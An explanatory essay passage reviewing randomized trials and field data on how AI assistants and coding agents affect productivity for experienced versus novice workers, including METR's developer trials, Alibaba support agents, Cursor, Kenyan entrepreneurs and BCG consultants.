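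### Why the programmers kept using AI

The programmers could have avoided the slowdown by not using AI. METR told them to use it only as much as they found helpful, yet they used it in about 84% of the labelled recordings of tasks where it was allowed. If they had known which tasks AI would slow down, they could have done those by hand, and AI should not have slowed them down on average.

Overoptimism is the most likely reason they didn't. Suppose the expert in the invented example believes the AI fails 10% of the time, when it really fails 40%. The expert expects to finish in 16.5 minutes and save 3.5, but on average takes 21 minutes and loses one. By the time the expert notices a failure, they have already spent 15 minutes describing the task, waiting for the AI and checking its output.

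Experience may not correct this mistake quickly, because an expert can be faster with AI on most tasks and still lose time overall. If the AI saves 5 minutes on each of six tasks where it succeeds and adds 10 minutes to each of four where it fails, the expert loses 10 minutes in total. Something similar could have happened in METR's trial, where Lijo calculates that AI may have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because the programmers did each task only once.

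Some programmers may have used AI because it made the work easier, even if it also slowed them down. Of the programmers in the trial, 69% kept using Cursor afterward. If it saved them effort, their choice was reasonable, and the time measurements don't measure that part of the benefit.

The experiment may also have encouraged the programmers to overuse AI. According to Newman, those who said they had used AI as they normally would accounted for only 70 of the 246 tasks. The others said they had been experimenting or using AI as much as possible. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference in how much AI slowed these groups, so overuse probably isn't the main reason for the slowdown.

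There is little evidence that a bit more practice would have helped. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before the trial, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. Too few programmers had used it for longer than that to show whether the slowdown changes later.

### How far the trial's result applies

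Becker and colleagues caution against concluding that AI slowed down most programmers in early 2025, or that it slows people down in other occupations. They think their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They also thought more reliable or faster tools might help even the programmers they studied, and METR's later experiment points in that direction, although its estimates are unreliable.

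The programmers also said the tasks were smaller than their normal work, because METR had asked them to split large tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible. This could have made the tasks easier for the AI, since small tasks tend to be clearly defined. But it could also have increased the slowdown, because a programmer who splits one large task into four may have to describe the background four times.

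The trial is good evidence that experts can lose time without noticing when they delegate familiar work. It provides weak evidence about the size of the effect, because it included only 16 programmers, and little evidence about current tools.

### Top performers at Alibaba

The Alibaba experiment provides evidence from much shorter tasks. *Generative AI in Action*, revised in November 2026, uses data from January and February 2024. The company randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer-service agents on Taobao, its main shopping platform. The agents answered chats about matters such as refunds, exchanges and delivery fees. The average chat lasted just under eight minutes, and agents usually had two or three open at once.

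The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore. The researchers estimated the effect of access to the assistant, whether or not an agent used it. They also divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Effect of access to the assistant | All agents | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
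|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −6.4% | −3.9% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −5.7% | No significant change |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −21.5 points | +7.0 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change | +0.9 points |

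On average, the assistant made agents slightly faster and their customers slightly happier, but no fewer customers came back with the same problem. The top fifth of agents identified problems a little faster but did not finish chats any sooner. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back.

The researchers also estimated that going from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would lower ratings for the top fifth of agents by about 1.5 points. These agents used suggestions in only 18% of their chats, so this implies a fall of about 0.28 points, which matches the effect of having access to the suggestions.

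The differences between the fifths are probably exaggerated. Because the researchers grouped agents by their earlier ratings, the top and bottom groups would drift towards the average even without AI. The researchers could use the control group to measure this drift within each fifth, but the published regressions do not list a separate change over time for each one.

The average ratings give some reason to suspect that the estimated effects include drift. Among agents with the assistant, the lowest fifth's average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. Drift alone would be expected to account for some of that gain, but the estimated effect of the assistant was 0.81, which is slightly more than the whole gain. In the top fifth, the average fell by only 0.16, less than the estimated decline of 0.28. The increase in repeat contacts is less likely to reflect drift, because the researchers did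 not group agents by repeat contacts, but it is also small. The assistant may well have harmed the top agents' work, though probably by less than the ratings suggest.

### How the assistant may have disrupted work

The researchers think the assistant led top agents to switch between chats more, making customers wait longer for replies. They measured how long agents spent writing in other chats before returning to the one they had left. This time increased only for the top fifth of agents, by an estimated 27%, though the statistical evidence for the increase is fairly weak.

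These agents also took 9% longer to reply over the whole chat. Most of the delay came in the later stages, after the assistant had made its suggestions, and replies in the final stage took 19% longer. The share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while the share who came back later hardly changed. Customers who return so quickly may well have felt that the agent left the conversation unfinished.

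All these figures compare using the assistant in every chat with never using it. Top agents used it in 18% of their chats, so the actual changes would have been about a fifth as large.

The researchers looked for other explanations. Top agents handled a similar mix of problems to the other groups, and the assistant's suggestions matched the final category of the problem about as often as for other agents. Access to the assistant did not significantly change how many chats top agents handled at once. They took about six seconds to decide whether to use a suggestion, compared with almost eight for the lowest fifth, so slow checking doesn't explain the result either.

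This evidence is consistent with disrupted work but does not prove it. If disruption is the explanation, the break-even condition leaves out the time lost to it. The assistant saved top agents a little time at the start of a chat, but they or their customers lost time later. A study that measured only how quickly agents identified problems would have found a gain in every group.

### Why top agents did not ignore it

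Agents could easily ignore the assistant, and about 18% of those with access never used it. The researchers found no significant effects on these agents' work, which suggests that any harm came from using the suggestions rather than from having them on the screen. Top agents used the suggestions less than half as often as the lowest-rated agents, so they were already fairly selective.

The top-ranked agents had an immediate reason to use the assistant, since one click replaced a message they would otherwise have typed. The drawbacks were harder to see because only about 15% of chats received a rating, and a customer who returned might have reached a different agent. Most top-ranked agents who answered a later survey said that the assistant had improved both their speed and their quality. Like METR's programmers, they may not have noticed a loss.

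The similarity is limited because all the agents had been in the job for less than a year. A ten-year veteran might be better at ignoring unhelpful suggestions, or have more settled habits for the assistant to disrupt.

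## The view that experience makes the tools more useful

Some researchers expect experienced workers to gain the most from AI tools. Once a tool writes the code or the report, a person's writing speed matters less. Someone still has to pick a task worth doing, describe it well enough for the tool to do it, and notice when the result is wrong. Experienced workers tend to be better at this, so AI tools could make their judgement more valuable.

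In economists' terms, this view treats judgement and AI as complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. For that to be true, veterans must gain more from AI than newcomers do. Better results with AI are not enough to show this, because veterans also get better results without it. Suppose a veteran gets 90 jobs in 100 right by hand and 95 with an agent, while a newcomer gets 20 right by hand and 60 with the agent. The veteran is still far ahead, but gains only 5 jobs while the newcomer gains 40, so judgement and the agent are not complements in this case.

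Most studies so far suggest the opposite. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas concludes that less skilled workers have usually benefited most, with notable exceptions. Those exceptions deserve attention partly because much of the older research tested assistants rather than agents.

### What an experienced person adds

For example, a payroll program might sometimes pay people twice. A newcomer asks an agent to stop the duplicate payments, and the agent makes the program block any second payment to the same person in a month. This also blocks legitimate payments to staff who hold two contracts. A veteran who knows about these staff mentions them in the request and asks for a test that covers them, so the same agent produces a usable program.

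*Agentic Much?* (2026), a paper on how programmers adopt coding agents, describes an earlier study of 19 developers that fits this example. The main barrier was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, and the agent succeeded more often when developers supplied it. The delegation view treats the same explanations as extra work. Both views can be right, since the veteran has more to explain and may be the only person who can explain it.

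Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent typically took about five actions per request from a novice and about twelve per request from an expert. Differences in the kind of work and user explained much of this gap. After adjusting for them, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from the bottom to the top.

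### Sarkar's study of Cursor's agent

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent released in November 2024 for Cursor, the code editor used in METR's early-2025 trial. His data cover 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an account of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. To estimate the effect on output, he compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not.

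After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, weekly merges (changes that a team accepts into its main code) rose 39% in the first group relative to the second. Developers did not undo a significantly larger share of merged changes over the next six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the share of bug fixes fell.

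Sarkar also found that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) had a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, even after he adjusted for role, sector and seniority. They were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before asking for code, and people who planned first accepted more of what the agent produced.

With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more suggestions. Cui and colleagues likewise found that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot. Sarkar argues that the pattern reverses with agents because autocomplete helps with typing, while an agent needs someone to instruct it and evaluate its work.

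*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports observations of 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience using agents on realistic tasks. They planned the work and checked the output carefully. All 13 had used agents before and none was a novice, so the observations cannot show whether experience made them careful.

### What merges and acceptance rates leave out

The 39% is an average for whole organisations, so it does not show whether experienced developers produced more. Junior staff could account for most of the increase. The comparison group had only eight organisations, so a hiring freeze or a product launch at one or two of them could also affect the estimate. A team can also merge more changes simply by splitting its work into smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues found that agents increased coding activity much more than they increased the number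 of projects.

Acceptance is even harder to interpret. A developer may accept code because it is right or because they did not look closely. In Sarkar's data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, a larger difference than that associated with 6.6 years of experience. Designers are unlikely to be better than engineers at specifying and judging code. They probably gave the agent easier tasks or checked its work less, and either could also explain part of the difference associated with experience.

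Checking has since become less common. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents save changes without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month. Even a careful reviewer's approval is a limited measure. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which project maintainers merged 83.8% of the changes Claude Code generated, but point out that this does not show whether the projects became more productive or their code got worse over the following months.

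The experience gap would be small even if every extra acceptance were a real success. In the earlier delegation example, the expert took 20 minutes by hand and 21 minutes with an AI that failed 40% of the time. A 6% higher success rate would raise successes from 60% to 63.6%. Since each failure takes 15 minutes to repair, this would save about half a minute on average, and the expert would still be slightly faster by hand.

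Cursor supplied the data and sells the agent, but its president, Oskar Schulz, was fairly cautious about the result. LeadDev quotes him as writing that no single metric is yet enough to determine how AI affects software engineering.

A follow-up study by Sarkar and Cursor covers 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports that messages about software architecture grew by 52% and messages about code review by 51%, compared with 15% for user interface styling. This is what one would expect if developers were spending more time on judgement, but it doesn't show that experienced developers gained more from doing so.

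### The experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs

The best evidence that AI can help stronger performers more comes from small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs between May and November 2023. Half got a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The others got a business guide, which almost nobody used.

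The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. One fast-food stall owner asked how to beat nearby competitors, and the assistant's ideas included unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and better hygiene. The average entrepreneur with access received about 24 suggestions in all.

The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had started in the top half did about 15% better with the assistant, and those in the bottom half did about 8% worse. The final version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the bottom half and says only that high performers "may have benefited". That caution is sensible because the data are also compatible with no gain for the top half. The evidence is stronger for the loss in the bottom half and for the difference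 between the groups.

Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the difference. The researchers randomized access separately among strong and weak performers, so they could compare each group with similar entrepreneurs without access, whose results would have regressed just as much.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. A program the researchers trained to tell strong performers' questions from weak performers' did no better than chance. The groups differed in what they did next. Among weak performers without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and those with it were 11.8 percentage points more likely to do so. Strong performers described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

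A simple calculation shows how the same advice can help one person and hurt another. If p is the chance that someone picks a good suggestion, then:

expected gain = p × benefit of a good suggestion − (1 − p) × loss from a bad one

Suppose a good suggestion raises profit by 30% and a bad one lowers it by 20%. An owner who picks good suggestions 70% of the time gains 15% on average (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20), while one who picks them only 24% of the time loses 8%. Anyone who picks good suggestions less than 40% of the time would be better off without the assistant.

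This would also explain why AI narrowed gaps between workers in customer support and in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. If nearly all of a tool's suggestions are good, the ability to choose among them adds little. Otis and colleagues make this argument, noting that earlier experiments gave people narrow tasks on which the AI's help was mostly good or mostly bad.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), a later article for managers by the same researchers, attributes the losses to weaker performers' lack of judgement. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. Money may also matter, since an owner with higher profits can afford a backup battery when the assistant suggests one, while an owner with no spare cash may find a discount the easiest advice to follow. The researchers' analysis of who followed which advice was exploratory, and they say they do not know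 whether better choices would have prevented the losses.

The strong performers were not veterans. The median participant was 26 and had run the business for one year. The trial therefore shows more about talent, or perhaps resources, than about long practice.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

In the Kenyan trial, entrepreneurs who had used ChatGPT before gained no more than those who had not, so skill with the tool, as opposed to knowledge of the subject, seems to have mattered little. The trial by Anand and Idan, dated May 2026, suggests the reverse.

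Researchers recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group earned 56% of the available points on average and the other group 48%. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, while only 9 dropped out of the group with it.

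Students' skill with ChatGPT predicted whether they gained from it, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who knew little about the subject could gain a lot, but mainly if they were skilled with the tool.

It is unclear how the researchers measured that skill. They list it among the things students rated in themselves, but later say they inferred it from the students' behaviour. They also had fewer than 180 students, so they could have missed a moderate effect of prior knowledge.

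One part of the trial suggests that subject knowledge does matter. Some beginners received a map of the topics to study and the order to study them in, so someone who knew the subject had in effect chosen their questions for them. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners using ChatGPT without a map, although the difference is only weakly significant. The map seemed to help most when a student was poor at using ChatGPT. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

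METR's programmers had the opposite mix of skills. They knew their projects well, but most were new to Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one participant who had already used Cursor for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with AI. That speedup could come from practice with the tool, or it could be chance, since only one person had that much practice.

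The main studies measured different skills:

| Study | What stands in for expertise | Kind of expertise | Compared with work without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar's Cursor study | Years of work experience | Mostly subject | Only for whole organisations |
| Otis and colleagues | Earlier revenue and profit | Subject, possibly resources | Yes |
| Anand and Idan | Skill at prompting and checking | Tool | Yes |
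| Anthropic | Claude's reading of the conversation | Subject and tool mixed | No |

None of them measures how much a person with ten years at a task gains from an agent compared with a newcomer doing the same task.

People also need to know their own limits. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes research in which the benefit of AI depended both on workers' ability and on how accurately they judged that ability. Accurate judgement helped them decide when to rely on the AI. Long practice doesn't guarantee such judgement, since the programmers METR studied were overoptimistic.

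### Do experienced users just choose better tasks?

Experienced people may get better results from agents because they use them more selectively. Suppose an agent produces acceptable code on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. A veteran with four easy tasks and six hard ones delegates only the easy ones and accepts 90% of the results. A newcomer with the same ten tasks delegates them all and accepts 60%. The veteran's acceptance rate is higher even though the agent does equally well for both on any given task.

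Sarkar's adjustments for role, sector and seniority would not remove this difference. The results can also depend on who uses agents. If sceptical veterans avoid them, the veterans in the data will be unusually keen on agents or well suited to them.

Supporters of the judgement view can reply that choosing tasks well is one of the skills in question. That is fair if the aim is to measure value gain, since a veteran who delegates the right tasks gets more from the agent. But it doesn't mean that experience makes the agent more useful on a given task. METR found that some developers had started attempting different kinds of task because of agents, so time savings are a poor guide to the value of their work.

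Anthropic partly addresses the objection by comparing sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and with users from similar occupations. Among novices, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% among users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached that standard 4% of the time and experts 15%.

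These comparisons make it less likely that task choice explains the whole gap. But Claude rated each person's expertise from the same conversation it used to judge success, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone having a bad session may therefore look like a novice. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so the results are better evidence that competence helps than that decades of practice do.

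A better test would give experienced and new workers the same tasks and randomly choose which ones they do with an agent. Neither group could then pick easy tasks for the agent, and the researchers could measure each group's gain against its own work without the agent.

### What the judgement view predicts

Such a test could include a fault in a ten-year-old program, which both its long-time maintainer and a new colleague try to fix. The knowledge view predicts that the newcomer gains more, because the maintainer already knows what the agent would suggest. The delegation view predicts that the maintainer gains only if the repair is long enough to be worth handing to the agent. The judgement view predicts that the maintainer gains more, because the newcomer cannot tell the agent what the repair must leave intact or see when the repair has broken something.

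The views also differ on how better tools would affect experienced people. The judgement view predicts that their advantage will grow if agents take on larger and less clearly defined jobs, because a poor instruction would waste more work. But if agents become so reliable that almost any result is acceptable, skill at catching errors should matter less, and experienced people would keep an advantage only in choosing and describing the work. The delegation view expects greater reliability to help experienced people.

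Training workers to use the tool would be another test. If experienced workers gain little because they are new to the tool, a short course should increase their gains. On the knowledge view, a course would help them little with familiar work, because even a perfectly written request would return an answer they already knew.

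## Which tasks gain most

Experienced workers may gain little because they already know the task well. The expert in the earlier delegation example lost a minute by handing over a familiar task. On a task from another field, the same person might be as slow by hand as the novice was, and save about half an hour by delegating it.

If AI helps mainly with unfamiliar tasks, experienced workers would gain little on average because they spend most of their time on familiar work. Suppose AI halves the time for unfamiliar tasks and does nothing for familiar ones. A veteran with 4 hours of unfamiliar work in a 40-hour week would save 2 hours, or 5%, while a newcomer with 20 hours of it would save 10 hours, or 25%.

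Two studies described earlier suggest that AI helps more with unfamiliar tasks. Customer-support agents saved more time on subjects they had rarely handled, and AI slowed METR's programmers more on tasks they knew well. But the gain also depends on how well the AI can do the task, which can differ sharply between tasks that look equally hard.

### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The trial took place in May and June 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Senior staff at the firm helped design tasks that resembled the consultants' ordinary work. Everyone first did one task without AI. For the main task, which was similar, one group had no AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on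 how to use it.

About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests about this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps and reached the last one about 25% sooner. Graders who did not know who had used AI rated the GPT-4 group's work 32% higher.

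Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that scores rose by 31% among consultants in the bottom half by earlier performance and by 11% among those in the top half. These figures compare consultants' scores with AI to their own scores on the first task, which was about a new drink, rather than to the scores of consultants who worked on the shoe without AI. The two halves average 21%, well below the 32% gain over the group without AI, so AI probably raised the top half's scores by more than 11%.

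Drift towards the average also exaggerates the difference in gains between the weaker and stronger halves. Across all groups, consultants who scored one point higher than a colleague on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main one, on average. The AI may have caused some of this narrowing, since two thirds of the consultants had it, but first-task scores were still a weak guide to later ones. The safest conclusion is that strong consultants gained too, perhaps not much less than weak ones.

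However, about half the participants had been at the firm for a year or less, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that more senior managers might get different results.

### When the AI gave the wrong answer

The other consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the notes. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

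| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Working time per correct answer | 45 minutes | 44 minutes | 44 minutes |

Across the two AI groups combined, the share of correct answers fell by 19 percentage points. The last row divides the average time by the share of correct answers. By that measure, AI saved almost no time, even before counting the cost to a company of investing in the wrong brand.

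A manager might not have noticed the problem, because graders who had not seen the correct answer judged the AI users' reports more coherent and persuasive, even when they compared only reports that reached the wrong conclusion. The training materials slightly improved the shoe plans but seem to have made the brand advice worse, although the evidence that they worsened the advice is fairly weak. Perhaps the training encouraged consultants to rely more on GPT-4.

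Consultants with more than a year at the firm were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand. This figure averages people with and without AI, so it shows that experience helped with the case but not that it protected anyone from the AI's mistake.

Capable people can do worse with AI on work close to their daily job, as they did on a case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. A single case designed this way cannot establish how often such failures occur in consulting.

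### The uneven boundary

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier". GPT-4 did well at planning a product launch but badly at reading a spreadsheet alongside interview notes, although a consultant would expect someone who can do the first to be able to do the second. Workers cannot easily tell when to trust AI, because how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

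The boundary has moved a long way since 2023. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, discusses the 2026 model GPT-5.5 in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future*. He notes that AI now easily does many things it used to do badly, such as maths and counting the letters in a word, but that its abilities are still uneven. The brand case is therefore not a reliable guide to what current models get wrong.

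Better models will not remove every failure of this kind, though. A more careful model could find the clue in the brand case because it was in the files, but no model could learn the unwritten knowledge of METR's programmers by reading more carefully.

### Consultants doing data science

In a later experiment at the same firm, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems outside their training (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). The experiment ran in March and April 2024, and 487 of the 573 consultants who began it finished. Half of the original sample could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and received brief training in it. The rest received training in using Google and websites that programmers consult. A separate group of 44 data scientists at the firm did the same tasks without AI as a benchmark.

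Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks: writing Python code to clean and analyse data, answering questions about statistics, and predicting football results. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT could help with but not solve alone.

ChatGPT raised consultants' scores by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between consultants and data scientists from 63 points to 14 in coding and from 32 to 12 in statistics. The coding score counts correct steps, so the consultants look closer to the data scientists than they would if only finished work counted. Only five consultants with ChatGPT, and none without it, got the whole coding task right.

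ChatGPT raised the scores of consultants who already felt comfortable with coding by 51 points in coding, 16 in statistics and 27 in prediction. Knowing something about the field therefore did not make the tool much less useful. With ChatGPT, these consultants came within 5 points of the data scientists in both coding and statistics.

The gains depended on having the tool. When consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the others. They were also worse than the others at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve. They may still have learned something, because the comparison group had spent the same hours studying with ordinary websites and may have learned just as much. But if people learn little from work they do with AI, a task may remain unfamiliar after they have done it, and they will need the tool again next time.

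The data scientists did not use ChatGPT in the experiment, so nobody knows whether they would have gained less from it than the consultants did.

### Writers, marketers and programmers at IG

A 2024 experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading company, tested AI with both specialists and outsiders. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Some participants, chosen at random, could use the company's own AI tools. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who wrote such articles as part of their job, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technologists, such as software developers (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

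Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores for the plans, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 8% |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 38% |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 34% |

With AI, all three groups produced plans of about the same quality, and the people who knew the task best gained least, as the match explanation predicts. A web analyst might well show the larger gain if asked to plan software, but the experiment did not test that. The 8% is a very rough estimate, because an even split would put only six web analysts on each side of the comparison.

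The results were different for writing the article. With AI, the marketing specialists scored 3.92, almost the same as the web analysts' 3.96. The technologists scored about 3.4 with or without AI. Being unfamiliar with a task therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will improve someone's work, even when the tool can help others.

The technologists may not have known which parts of the AI's draft to keep. In interviews reported in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), technologists said they had cut promotional language and shortened the text, as they would for technical documentation. Some removed the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketing specialists had not written such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like.

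This supports the judgement view, but the interviews cannot establish the cause. Harvard Business Review also reports that many technologists pasted in the AI's suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their editing made good drafts worse. The researchers could check this by having the same graders score the unedited AI drafts. If those drafts scored 3.9, the technologists' changes made them worse, and if they scored 3.4, the marketing specialists must have improved them.

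AI also saved time. Averaged over all participants, planning took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without it, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it. The technologists' articles may therefore have been no better but much quicker to produce, which would still benefit a company that needs an adequate article quickly.

Together, the planning and writing results suggest that experienced people may gain most on work close to their own field. They cannot do this work quickly without AI, but they know enough to judge the AI's output.

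### A small program and a large project

The contrast is widest in programming. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server, a program that returns a file when someone requests it. About half could use GitHub Copilot. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 56%. The margin of error for that reduction runs from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

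The task suited an AI assistant unusually well. The instructions specified exactly what the server should return in each case. The programmers could see the twelve automatic tests and run them as often as they liked to check whether their code worked. They didn't have to understand ten years of earlier decisions or satisfy a colleague's review. Peng and colleagues point out that they did not study collaboration on large projects or code quality.

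In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. This trial and the 2022 Copilot trial had different participants, tools and tasks, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of any one of these. But weaker tools cannot explain the worse result in METR's trial, because its programmers had much better AI than Copilot in 2022.

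Trials in ordinary workplaces fall in between. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, observes that every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain than Peng and colleagues did, and that the largest field experiment, by Cui and colleagues, found about half the gain. The real difference is bigger, because Peng's percentage measures time saved and Cui's measures added output. Cutting a task from 161 minutes to 71, as in Peng's study, lets a programmer do 126% more such tasks per hour, while developers in Cui's experiment completed 26% more pull requests per week. Part of that difference arises because developers spend much of the week on things other than writing code.

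In the web-server trial, Copilot saved about 8 minutes less for each extra year of programming experience, though this could be due to chance. It saved about 12 minutes more for each extra hour that a person usually programmed per day. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a company trial in which developers were about 21% faster with AI, also found larger gains among those who programmed for more hours a day, but that difference was not statistically significant. Long experience and heavy current practice may therefore have opposite effects, and a study that treats them as the same thing could find no effect of either.

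### Sorting the tasks

The table sorts these results by four features of the task. "E" marks what the experiment measured or built into its design, and "I" marks an inference from the description of the work.

| Task and workers | Familiar to the worker | Clear goal | Cost of checking | Unwritten context | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an article, web analysts | Yes (E) | Fairly (I) | Low (I) | Little (I) | Score up 8% (E) |
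| Planning an article, outsiders | No (E) | Fairly (I) | Low (I) | Little (I) | Score up 34–38% (E) |
| Writing an article, technologists | No (E) | Less so (I) | High (I) | Much (I) | Score unchanged (E) |
| Data science, consultants | No (E) | Mostly (I) | High (I) | Little (I) | Scores up 17–49 points (E) |
| Developing a shoe, consultants | Partly (I) | Fairly (I) | Low (I) | Little (I) | Quality up 32% (E) |
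| Choosing a brand, consultants | Partly (I) | Yes (E) | High (I) | Little (E) | Correct answers down 19 points (E) |
| Small web server, freelancers | Unknown | Yes (E) | Very low (E) | Little (I) | Time down 56% (E) |
| Own large project, METR's programmers | Yes (E) | Varied (I) | High (E) | Much (I) | Time up 19% (E) |

AI helped in every case with little unwritten context except the brand case, where the researchers had planted a trap. It didn't help in either case with a lot of unwritten context, though the workers were familiar with one of them. Unwritten context may therefore matter more than familiarity, but eight results from different tools and workers are too few to separate the two effects. Most of the context ratings are also inferred, and only the first two rows compare people who knew a task with people who didn't, using the same task and tool.

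In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that workers improve more with AI when they know the particular project. They also find that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones is mixed. The reason may be that knowing a project helps little on a short exercise but is necessary for directing the AI through a complicated job.

The table has no example of a familiar task that has a clear goal, is quick to check and depends on little unwritten context, though such tasks are common in offices. A payroll clerk might compare 300 timesheets with the rota every month, knowing that the totals must agree. The delegation view implies that even an experienced clerk could save time here, because they could reuse the instructions and would spot a wrong total at once. The closest evidence is Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, in which strong writers saved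 about as much time as anyone else. But a clerk who has done this for ten years may already have a spreadsheet that does most of the comparison, so the AI would save only the few minutes that remain.

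## Whether newer tools have changed the result for experienced workers

Most of the small gains described so far come from tools that are now out of date. The customer-support assistant ran on a model from 2020, and METR's programmers used Cursor's agent when it was a few months old. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so experienced workers may now gain more. Some evidence suggests that they do, but it is weak, partly because many of these workers no longer want to work without AI.

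### METR's second experiment

In August 2025 METR began a new trial with the latest tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. The median developer had ten years of experience. METR again randomized access to AI for each task, and the data cover more than 800 tasks.

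| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. METR (2026) describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown.

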